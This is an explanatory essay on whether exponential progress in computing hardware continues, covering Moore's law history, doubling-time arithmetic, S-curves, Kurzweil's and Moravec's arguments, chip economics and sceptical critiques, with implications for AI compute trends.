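# Does progress in computing and communications ever stop? The argument, the historical record and what they imply for AI

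## What the claim says and how progress is measured

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. The law is an empirical trend, not a law of physics. Memory, storage and computer networks show similar trends, each at its own rate.

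People have long disagreed about whether such trends end. One side says they don't, because computing and communication devices are so fundamental to the economy that somebody will always pay for a better generation of them. Kressel's essay for the OECD, *The end of Moore's Law?*, supports the premise, calling microelectronics central to practically all industrial products, "from kitchen appliances to power generators". The conclusion that progress will never end needs more argument. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, states it unusually plainly. Kelly accepts that any single exponential trend flattens out in time, but he expects a new technology to take over from each one that does, so that Moore's law, once redefined, "will never end". His reasons are only partly economic, since he thinks the improvement comes from the physics of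 making things small, and that money and institutions mostly set its speed.

### Three readings of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that devices keep improving at some rate, however low. This would be true even if engineers needed fifty years to double what a chip can do. It is false only if improvement stops completely, so that the machines on sale in ten or twenty years are no faster, cheaper or more energy-efficient than today's.

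More often people mean that improvement continues at a constant exponential rate. The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth, then stays the same for decades. By this standard, a slowdown counts as stopping. Kressel reports that industry sources expect transistor density to double over ten years, rather than the two years of Moore's law. If they are right, density will keep improving, but more slowly than the constant rate requires. Moore took roughly this position. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told a conference of circuit engineers that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever. When a questioner asked about the law hitting a wall, he answered that the end would come gradually.

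The claim can also be that AI systems keep getting more capable as hardware improves. In this version, "stopping" means that extra computation no longer produces better systems, which could happen even while chips improve every year. AI could also improve while chips do not, since developers can buy more chips or write better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. For frontier models that cost fell about five- to tenfold a year, which the paper attributes to economic forces and better algorithms as well as better hardware.

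People easily confuse these readings. A chart of ever faster chips is evidence that improvement will continue. It is much weaker evidence that the rate will hold, and alone it is no evidence about AI.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore made his first forecast as research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, before Intel existed. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. The points showed the number of components per circuit at which each component cost least. Putting more components on a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But past a certain number, so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the lowest-cost number at 50. It had roughly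 doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least another ten years. He forecast that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined whether the growth could last. Components per chip had doubled every year since 1959, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together explained a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate one component from the next. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because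 the best designs already left almost no idle space. He therefore forecast that by the end of the decade a doubling would take about two years instead of one.

The slowdown came almost at once. Moore recalled in 2003 that he had counted on a few more years of fast growth from a new type of memory chip, which turned out to be prone to errors. He also pointed out that he had never given the eighteen-month figure often attributed to him. A colleague at Intel derived it from processor performance, which rose somewhat faster than the number of components.

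The different readings of the claim already lead to different conclusions about this early history. The constant rate of annual doubling lasted about fifteen years, and the slower trend that followed kept the same name. ("I changed the slope in 1975 and nobody cared," Moore joked.) The exponential was always the product of several processes, and the largest of them ran out first.

### The arithmetic of doubling

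A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(10/T) each decade. With Moore's doubling time of two years, it grows by 41% a year and by a factor of 2^5 = 32 each decade.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7-fold |
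| 10 years | 7% | 2-fold |

Small differences in doubling time compound. If two quantities start out equal, the one that doubles every 18 months will be about three times as large after a decade as the one that doubles every two years, and about ten times as large after two decades.

### What to measure

The number of transistors on a chip does not measure the chip's speed or cost. Cost per transistor is the price of a chip divided by that number, and on Moore's figures the average fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in thirty-five years. Clock speed, measured in hertz, is the number of steps a chip's circuits take per second. All three measures improved together for decades, until heat kept clock speeds from rising much further around 2005. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. Programs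 that cannot divide their work among several processors gain little from this.

Kressel describes another case in which progress appears to have stopped by one measure but not by another. The smallest transistors have started to cost more per unit to make, reversing the old pattern, but complete systems still improve because engineers stack circuits in layers and move memory and communications closer to the logic.

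Price-performance is the computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, calculates it for AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. It adds up the peak performance of all the accelerators sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips and price-performance began to roughly double each year. Someone looking at the data in mid-2024 could have mistaken a pause between two products for the end of the trend.

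The measure has weaknesses. Peak performance figures come from specification sheets, and real programs achieve less. Prices include the seller's profit, so a dollar can buy more computation just because a manufacturer has cut its margin. Price-performance can also grow much more slowly than performance. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI estimates that it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar.

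Performance per chip also differs from computation per joule, the work a chip does with a unit of energy. Engineers usually quote the latter as operations per second per watt, which is the same thing because a watt is one joule per second. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance in a common 16-bit number format grew by 36% a year, and in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that energy efficiency grew by 40% a year. These rates and the 49% for price-performance cover different periods and sets of chips, so they can be compared only roughly. Although the three rates look similar, ten years of growth at each would raise performance about 22-fold, energy efficiency about 29-fold and price-performance about 54-fold.

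Communication needs two further measures. Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a link carries, and latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared equipment from around 1980 with its successors of around 2000 in four technologies. Bandwidth had improved between 120 and 2,200 times, while latency had improved only 4 to 20 times. Part of the reason is that engineers can add bandwidth by running more wires or fibres side by side, but this does not make a signal travel faster. Light needs a microsecond to cover 300 metres, so no future network will carry a signal that far in less time.

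Computing has so many measures that an optimist can always find one that is rising. Kelly regards changing the measure as part of how progress works. Makers of digital cameras increased the number of pixels exponentially until buyers had enough and wanted better pictures in low light instead, which started a new curve. The essay in The Technium traces the same shift in chips, from components to transistors to transistors per dollar. This is a fair description of what buyers want, but it is far too generous as a test of the claim, because a prediction that may switch to another quantity whenever the first one stalls can hardly fail. Sceptics can cheat in the other direction by picking a measure that has stalled, such as clock speed. Kressel believes that no reliable general metric of computing progress exists. The practical answer is to name the quantity before looking at the record.

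Measured progress also depends on which computers are measured. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018) argues that, as users move from one common type of processor to specialised chips, an improvement to one type of chip no longer benefits everyone. Some applications end up in a "fast lane" and others in a slow one. AI accelerators could then improve rapidly while the chips that run a payroll system barely improve.

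### The S-curve

The main alternative to endless exponential growth is the S-curve: growth that starts exponentially, slows at an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling. Its usual mathematical form is the logistic equation:

dn/dt = r · n · (1 − n/K)

Here n is the quantity that grows, such as the density of transistors or the number of people who own a device, and t is time, so dn/dt is the speed at which n changes. The constant r is the growth rate that n would have with no limit in sight. K is the ceiling. While n is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, the equation reduces to dn/dt = r · n, and n doubles every (ln 2)/r years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. As n approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The solution is

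n(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−rt)), with A = (K − n₀)/n₀

where n₀ is the value of n at time zero and e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. The inflection point, where the curve is steepest, lies at n = K/2.

Forecasting is hard early in the curve because the percentage growth rate has fallen only slightly. It is still 99% of its original value at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% at 10% of the ceiling. With noisy data, nobody can tell such a curve from a pure exponential or estimate the ceiling, K, with any confidence. A long straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore compatible with a ceiling not far above.

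However, a ceiling on one technology need not be a ceiling on computing. When a technology brings diminishing returns, the industry may switch to a new one with a higher ceiling (K), which is called a technology jump. A series of overlapping S-curves can add up to something close to a steady exponential, and The Technium gives hard disk density as an example. But the combined growth stays steady only if each new technology is ready before the old one flattens and then grows about as fast. Progress plateaus if the new technology arrives late, and continues at a slower rate if it arrives on time but grows more slowly.

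### Where the positions divide

The first of the three positions in this dispute is that progress sustains itself. On this view, computing is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it and that better devices attract new buyers, whose money pays for further improvement. The position's best-known advocates, the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, trace the trend back to machines older than the chip. Opponents who expect a ceiling reply that every technology so far has reached one, and that repeated success in moving to a new technology does not guarantee that the next move will succeed.

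Others think progress lasts only while people fund and coordinate it. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore revised the rate in Moore's law after ten years, despite the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry. If the trend is partly a target that companies agree to meet, they can change the target or miss it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether successor technologies will arrive in time and keep up the pace of progress. Moore doubted that anything would entirely replace silicon. He said that well over $100 billion of research had gone into the existing technology by 2003, and that a rival would have to reach the same level more or less in one step. This argument is about the cost of entry, so it leaves room for improvements built on silicon.

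Progress also depends on whether buyers keep paying, and spending on chips can outgrow the economy for a long time but not indefinitely. The chip industry's revenue had grown by about 14% a year for thirty-five years when Moore extended that trend and the trend in world output into the future. The two lines met in 2017, when chips would have made up the entire world economy.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes most AI progress to scale. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation roughly accounts for the difference, since 3.5 times the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance is about 5.2. The figures cover somewhat different periods, so the comparison is approximate. If chips stopped getting cheaper, developers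 would have to raise their spending about fivefold a year to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

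## The case that progress sustains itself

The case that progress sustains itself is partly historical and partly economic. Each time a technology has reached its limits, a new one has replaced it. Growing sales fund the replacement, and fierce competition pushes companies to develop it.

### One technology after another

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Hans Moravec (1998) collected data on about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 and calculated how many million instructions per second (MIPS) each provided per $1,000. He estimated that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had made calculation about a thousand times faster by 1940 than it was by hand in 1900. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold. These figures imply a doubling time of about four years before 1940 and two years from 1940 to 1980. The doubling time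 shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be about 12 months by the late 1990s.

Moravec attributed the whole curve to miniaturisation. Small parts have less inertia, so they switch faster and use less energy, and more of them fit into the same space. Engineers first shrank the moving parts, from gears to small electrical contacts to bunches of electrons. Then they shrank the structure around the electrons, from thumb-sized vacuum tubes to fly-sized transistors to specks on an integrated circuit. This explanation gives the pattern a physical cause, since each new technology took further an approach that had already worked.

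Moravec also had an answer for engineers who thought progress was about to end. In the mid-1970s, chips held about 10,000 components, with details close to 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and many experienced engineers warned in print that this was almost the limit. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. So few impurity atoms defined each component that chance variation would soon ruin most of them. Heat, interference between wires and stray radiation were all getting worse. Chipmakers overcame these problems with shorter-wavelength light, more precise ways of implanting impurities, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the engineers had hardly noticed them because their job was to perfect the existing process.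 Once the need became urgent, companies spent heavily to bring the solutions into production.

Moravec thought that newspapers and magazines repeated the mistake in 1996, when they reported that progress in electronics might end within about a decade. One of their reasons was that a new chip factory cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers and at a higher unit cost, so the expense reflected competition in a huge market rather than a limit on progress. He also named single-electron transistors and quantum dots as possible successors to the ordinary transistor. They work by the interference of electron waves and improve as they shrink, and he expected such devices to start appearing in ordinary circuits within about ten years. Progress did continue past the predicted end, but chipmakers achieved it by refining the silicon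 transistor instead of replacing it.

Ray Kurzweil turned the pattern into a general law. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines, from the equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computer to which he dictated the essay. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002) lists the five technologies, or "paradigms", that these machines used: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. He expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries, so he does not claim that growth is endless.

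On Kurzweil's data the doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and to about one year by 2001. He explains this acceleration with a small model. Let V be the computation that a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computation. More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computation in use:

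V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁ · c₂ · N · W, so knowledge grows at the rate c₁ · c₂ · N. If spending is constant, growth is exponential. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to the machines was

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

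This formula implies a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for AI accelerators sold between 2023 and 2025 was 1.7 years. The two measures count different things, but the gap suggests that growth continued without accelerating as the formula implies.

Kurzweil's model also fits poorly with what the industry spent. If the growth rate is proportional to spending, a hundredfold increase in spending should make progress a hundred times faster. Chip revenue, a rough stand-in for spending, rose almost a hundredfold in thirty-five years at the 14% a year that Moore reported. Kurzweil's doubling time only halved, from two years to one, over roughly the same period. Inflation explains some of the rise in revenue, but far from all of it. Each further improvement must have cost far more than the one before, and the industry needed rapidly growing revenue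 just to stay near its old pace.

Both men used their curves to predict when hardware would match the human brain. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first rough estimate of the requirement was 10^12 operations per second. By 1998 he had raised it to 10^14, and Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 is 200 times higher still. Kurzweil argues that such disagreements shift the date by only a few years, because a factor of 200 is less than eight doublings. That is true if the doubling time is one year. At Epoch AI's 1.7 years, the delay would be thirteen years, and if the trend stopped before hardware reached the higher figure, the delay would be permanent.

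### Growth at three levels

Faster chips are of little use if the rest of the computer cannot keep up or nobody buys it. Some computer scientists have therefore argued that exponential growth must happen at three levels at once: the chip, the complete system around it, and the community of people who adopt it. If one level falls behind, it holds back the other two.

The argument starts with the fact that a bit of information stays the same however small the switch that stores it. A computer's useful output is the number of computational steps it performs per second or per unit of energy, and a chip performs them with huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Twice as many parts can perform roughly twice as many steps. To fit them into the same area, engineers have to make each part about 30% shorter and narrower, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half. Cars have no equivalent, because they have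 to carry passengers of a fixed size and weight. Improving a car from 50 to 1,600 miles per gallon would take only five doublings, or ten years at the pace of Moore's law, but no known design could achieve it.

This explains why computing could improve so much more than transport, but not how shrinking could continue once the parts are a few atoms wide, so the argument also needs technology jumps. For nearly thirty years designers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking transistors keeps the power used per unit of chip area constant, to make each generation faster without making it hotter. When the rule stopped working, they jumped to chips with several processors, which made progress depend much more on the second level, the system.

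Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up when a fraction p of a program has to run in sequence and n processors share the rest:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If p is 10%, a hundred processors make the program only about 9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. On this calculation, adding processors would soon become pointless. John Gustafson, a computer scientist, pointed out that people with more processors can also work on more data. If the shared part of the job grows in proportion to n while the sequential part stays the same, the amount of work done in a given time rises by a factor of

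p + (1 − p) · n

With the same 10% and a hundred processors, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of about 90. Database queries and email divide up well because each processor can handle a different part of the data. Amdahl's limit still applies to anyone who needs one fixed calculation to finish sooner, but Gustafson's formula describes much of what large computers do. The fastest machines became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling in speed about every 1.3 years. They outpaced Moore's law partly because their builders combined more and more chips.

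Adoption is the third level. In the simplest model, every user persuades others to adopt a new technology at a constant rate, so the number of users grows exponentially at first, then levels off in an S-curve as non-users become scarce. Because every product saturates its market this way, companies can keep growing only by moving to another product or use whose market is still young, ideally when the old curve reaches its inflection point. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, thought it was time to move when a technology appeared that did the same job ten times better.

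The three levels reinforce one another. Better chips make better systems possible, better systems attract users, and users pay for better chips. A 2017 forecast based on this account was that exponential growth would probably continue for decades, passing from one technology to the next. The account explains well how growth has lasted so far, but it requires all three levels to keep up, which is a demanding condition. If each level had a 90% chance of keeping up for another decade, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three would keep up would be only 73%. In reality the chances are not independent, because strong sales help both chip and system designers and weak sales would hurt both.

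### How sales pay for the next generation

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) sets out a broader economic theory of technologies that grow with their markets. A general-purpose technology is widely used, has room to improve for a long time, and encourages its users to invent things of their own as it improves. A cheaper chip, for example, makes it worthwhile to design a digital camera or a mobile phone. Part of what people pay for the new device funds the next generation of chips, which makes further devices worthwhile.

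The same theory explains why this loop may run too slowly. A chipmaker receives only part of the value that others create with its chips, so it has less incentive to invest than would be best for the economy. Companies that might invent new uses also hold back when they cannot tell what the next chip will be able to do.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity with information technology. They found that electricity spread more broadly through the US economy, though they thought information technology was technologically more revolutionary. They took the steep and continuing fall in the price of information technology as a reason for optimism about economic growth. But electricity is an awkward precedent for the claim that a technology will keep improving exponentially because the economy depends on it. The economy depends on electric motors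 and lighting as much as ever, and neither doubles in performance every two years. Dependence guarantees that people will keep buying a technology, but whether their spending improves it depends on physics and engineering.

Each advance also takes more money. Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, or grows about 19% a year. Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). The price of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon rose at about the same rate, from around $100,000 in 1974 to over $20 million in 2004.

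Rising manufacturing costs do not necessarily make chips more expensive. Manufacturers cut chips from a disc of silicon called a wafer, and each new generation of the manufacturing process traditionally doubled the number of transistors on it. If processing the wafer costs 40% more, each transistor still becomes 30% cheaper, since 1.4/2 = 0.7. The manufacturer must still sell enough transistors to pay for the factory.

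This depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price, so revenue (price times quantity) is proportional to P^(1−ε). As prices fall, revenue rises if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that the price of computation falls by 30% a year.

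| Price elasticity | Quantity sold, yearly change | Revenue, yearly change | Revenue after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +33% | −7% | 0.5 times |
| 1.0 | +43% | 0% | unchanged |
| 1.2 | +53% | +7% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% | 6 times |

Under Rock's law, a leading factory costs about 5.7 times as much after ten years. At an elasticity of 1.5, revenue grows slightly faster than the cost of a factory, so the industry can afford each new generation as easily as the last. At 1.2, revenue doubles over the decade, but a factory takes up nearly three times as large a share of it. At 0.8, the market looks healthy because people still buy a third more computation every year, but the industry's revenue halves over the decade.

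Revenue keeps pace with factory costs only if

ε ≥ 1 + ln(1.19) / −ln(0.7)

which is about 1.49. The loop in the example therefore works with almost nothing to spare. The condition also gets stricter when progress slows. If prices fall by only 20% a year, the elasticity has to be at least 1.78, so a slowdown in the technology can weaken the revenue that might have ended it.

New uses keep the elasticity high, and the theory of general-purpose technologies supports the optimists on this point. Demand for a product with one use saturates, but computing has repeatedly attracted new buyers. Chip revenue cannot outgrow the economy forever, though, so eventually either the elasticity must fall or prices must fall more slowly. Chipmakers can sustain progress for longer by building fewer leading-edge factories, since Rock's law describes the cost of each factory, not the number needed, but the whole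 industry then depends on fewer companies. The loop can also run in reverse. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* argues that this is happening as buyers of specialised chips stop sharing the cost of general-purpose ones.

### Competition

Competition pushes chipmakers to keep investing in new generations of chips. Conversable Economist describes Moore's law as also a threat to them, because a company that fails to keep up gets left behind. Moravec gives a similar account of the postwar pace, in which companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it and companies that fell short lost business. A company may therefore pay for a new generation even when it expects a poor return, since it would otherwise lose its existing customers.

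In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician Vernor Vinge extended this argument to governments. He expected machines more intelligent than people to appear between 2005 and 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and cited earlier work by Moravec. He argued that if such machines are possible, someone will build them, even if every government understands and fears the danger. Each advance in automation, he wrote, brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

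Competition of this kind can replace ordinary demand for a while. A government that is afraid of falling behind may pay for chips that no consumer would buy, so progress could survive an elasticity below 1. But Vinge's argument is only about whether people would choose to stop, and doesn't show that the next improvement is physically possible or affordable. He knew this, and in the same essay he describes a future in which hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would be some very powerful machines and "an end of progress". His argument also weakens if rising costs leave fewer rivals, because two or three can watch each other and reach an agreement more easily than twenty.

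A more recent advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), published by MIT Technology Review in April. He argues that people misjudge exponential trends because they evolved for a linear world, a complaint Kurzweil made twenty-five years earlier. Suleyman mainly cites the computation behind leading AI models, which he says has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from about 10^14 FLOP (floating-point operations) to more than 10^26. This works out at 5.6-fold a year, or a doubling every five months. He thinks the explosion has only just begun.

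People probably do underestimate exponential growth, but that does not show how long a particular trend will last. Better chips account for only a small part of the trillionfold increase. If price-performance had grown at Epoch AI's 49% a year for all sixteen years, it would have risen about 600-fold. The remaining factor of more than a billion came from larger budgets and from using the chips more fully. The increase started from only 10^14 operations, which a single modern accelerator can perform in less than a second. Developers could increase their spending enormously from there, but they cannot increase it by another factor of a billion. Suleyman's figure is good evidence that companies have been willing to pay for more computation, but it is little help in predicting whether computation will keep getting cheaper.

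### How much past jumps prove

Moravec and Kurzweil both chose their machines after the successful ones were known. Kurzweil calls his 49 machines "famous", and a computer often becomes famous because it is unusually fast or cheap for its time. Technologies that failed early left few machines to plot. In the caption to his graph, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Moravec credits students in a New York University class with the data for 1987 to 1994. He also notes that the points for the 1990s lie closer together, probably because competition drove weak machines off the market more quickly. If the earlier data include more mediocre machines than the later data, the fitted curve rises too steeply and overstates the acceleration.

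The choice of which machines to include cannot explain the main trend, because no choice could make a flat record rise a millionfold in forty years. The claim that progress is accelerating is much less secure, and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi and others have disputed Kurzweil's account of it.

Predicting the next jump from earlier ones is harder than extending a curve. Kurzweil counts at least four successful jumps, which is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. After four successes this is 5/6, or 83%. The probability that the next four jumps all succeed is 5/9, or 56%. These odds favor one more jump but fall far short of guaranteeing endless progress.

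The rule considers only how many jumps succeeded, but we know a good deal more about them. Earlier jumps led to switches that were smaller or had far more room to shrink, and transistors are now so small that little room remains. A successor would also have to catch up with the research already done on silicon, as Moore warned, whereas the transistor faced no such obstacle when it replaced the vacuum tube. But the industry now has far more money and many more researchers than the makers of vacuum tubes ever had. Moravec's story of the 1970s also suggests that a solution may exist even if the people running today's factories cannot see one.

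The count of four also depends on how we define a jump. The integrated circuit was a new way of making and connecting transistors, and putting several processors on a chip was a new way of arranging them. If changes like these count, jumps are common and another one is very likely, though it may bring only a modest gain. If only a new kind of switch counts, the last jump was to the transistor, invented in 1947. Almost eighty years of progress since then have come from improving that one device. This is strong evidence that engineers can refine a switch for much longer than experts expect, but it also means they have had little recent practice in replacing one.

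## The case that every technology reaches a ceiling

Anything physical that grows exponentially eventually runs short of space, energy, materials or buyers. Its growth then slows and traces an S-curve, so an exponential trend may be only the early part of one. This general claim is hard to dispute. Kurzweil accepts it for each technology, and Moore accepted it for every physical quantity. But nobody can use it to work out how high the ceiling is, and a ceiling three doublings away matters far more than one a hundred doublings away.

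### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Imagine two technologies that both start at a level of 1 and at first double every two years. One has a ceiling of 10,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000. The logistic equation gives these levels:

| Year | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.9 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 929 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 2,906 | 3,935 | 4,096 |
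| 30 | 7,662 | 24,681 | 32,768 |
| 40 | 9,906 | 91,294 | 1,048,576 |

After ten years the two technologies differ by 0.3%, and after twenty years by 9%. While the level n is far below both ceilings, K₁ and K₂, the proportional gap between the curves is approximately

n · (1/K₁ − 1/K₂)

When one ceiling is ten times the other, the technology with the lower ceiling is only 0.9% behind the other when it reaches 1% of that ceiling. Chips released in the same year differ by much more than that. Growth rates help little in telling the curves apart. By year 20, the doubling time has lengthened from 2 years to 2.2 on the lower curve and to 2.02 on the higher one. The difference becomes obvious only when the lower curve is close to its inflection point, which it reaches in year 27.

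A higher ceiling also delays the slowdown less than one might expect. The higher curve reaches its inflection point in year 33, less than seven years after the lower one, because a ceiling ten times higher allows only 3.3 more doublings. Someone who underestimates the ceiling tenfold will predict the slowdown less than seven years too early, provided that growth is exponential until then.

A slowdown can mislead forecasters too. On a logistic curve the growth rate is r(1 − n/K), so anyone who knows the original rate r and the current rate g can calculate the ceiling as

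K = n / (1 − g/r)

In the mid-1970s the doubling time of Moore's law went from one year to two, which halved the growth rate. Applied to that slowdown, the formula puts the ceiling at twice the level at the time, or about 130,000 components per chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. The formula fails here because the slowdown came from one source of growth running out while the others continued.

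In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented transistor counts for processors from 1975 to 2025 and concluded that Moore's law is definitely slowing. His data are good evidence of a slowdown, but we cannot use them to work out where a ceiling would be unless we also know what is causing the slowdown.

### Did the data ever fit the law?

*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) rejected the debate about when the law would end, arguing that no end was in sight because the law "never was valid". Tuomi's main complaint was that people kept changing what the law measured. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chips that were cheapest per component. By 1975 he was counting those on the most complex chips anyone could make. In the 1980s the law came to mean a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s a doubling of processor power, then of computing power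 at a fixed cost. With so many versions in use, people could always choose data that seemed to confirm one of them.

Tuomi also rechecked Moore's 1975 calculation. The last chip in Moore's data was a 16,384-bit memory device. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but treated it as having 64,000 when he worked out where the growth had come from. With 32,000 components, the factor he credited to "cleverness" would be 50 instead of 100. The chip was atypical, and Intel stopped making it after a few months. Moore redrew the trend in 1979, this time as the greatest complexity that technology allowed, and most of the Intel chips on the chart fell 10 to 1,000 times below the line.

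These criticisms are fair, but they weaken the case for exponential growth less than Tuomi claimed. Growth from one component in 1959 to 64,000 in 1975 is 16 doublings in 16 years. With 32,000 components it is 15 doublings, which lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to about 13. Even if the endpoint is moved to 1979, when Intel introduced its first 64-kilobit memory chip, the doubling time is only about 15 months. Kurzweil's 2003 reply to Tuomi defended the exponential on similar grounds, since growth can be exponential whatever the exact doubling time. His own case also uses calculations per second per $1,000, so a miscounted memory chip hardly affects it. Tuomi's stronger point is that a precise law needs a fixed measure, and Moore's law did not have one.

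His economic argument challenges the optimists more directly. Moore originally considered only manufacturing costs and assumed that buyers would take whatever the factories could make. Tuomi thought the industry had worked roughly this way for decades, with supply exceeding what users needed. He expected Moore's law to become a worse guide as chips became more important to the economy, because the industry would lose the unusual conditions in which it had grown up. Optimists expect the opposite. Tuomi probably underrates demand, though, because the industry needed chip sales to pay for its next factories.

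### Running out of ideas

Progress could also end because engineers run out of worthwhile things to try. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* predicts that the real cost of useful computing will flatten, perhaps in about 30 years. The essay argues, while acknowledging uncertainty, that people try many ways of making a product, settle on the best one and then move on to other problems. This happened with cement, and the essay predicts the same for chips.

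The chip industry has already tried a great deal, and it has twice rejected the idea of printing circuits with X-rays. Transistors are only dozens of atoms wide, and making them smaller lets more current leak through. Designers of AI accelerators have turned to stacking memory chips in towers next to the processor, but each extra layer costs more and sits farther from the circuits that use it. According to the essay, the best hope for AI hardware is to put memory and arithmetic in the same place, and after that there will be decades of small refinements but few big ideas.

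The essay casts equal doubt on successors to silicon. Optical components must be about as large as the wavelength of the light they carry, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The essay presents them as the most promising alternative because they can carry many signals at once, but several companies that set out to build optical computers now make optical links for ordinary data centres. Analog machines store values as continuous quantities, so small changes in temperature or manufacturing corrupt the results. Quantum computers need extreme cold and many spare components to correct errors, and they speed up only certain problems.

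Much of this case rests on the observation that a successor to silicon would be worth a trillion dollars, yet nobody has built one. That is good evidence that a successor would not be easy to build. But as one reader of the essay objected, reasoning this way comes close to assuming that anything possible would already exist. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints today's finest circuits, was an unsolved problem for decades before chipmakers could use it in production.

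The author also expects little from AI in chip design, because arranging the parts of a chip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds the best arrangement quickly for large cases. This argument is weak because chipmakers only need arrangements better than the ones they have, and such gains, though finite, can be large. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review by a specialist in chip design, describes an optimisation method that cut the power used by Intel chips by 30% despite such obstacles.

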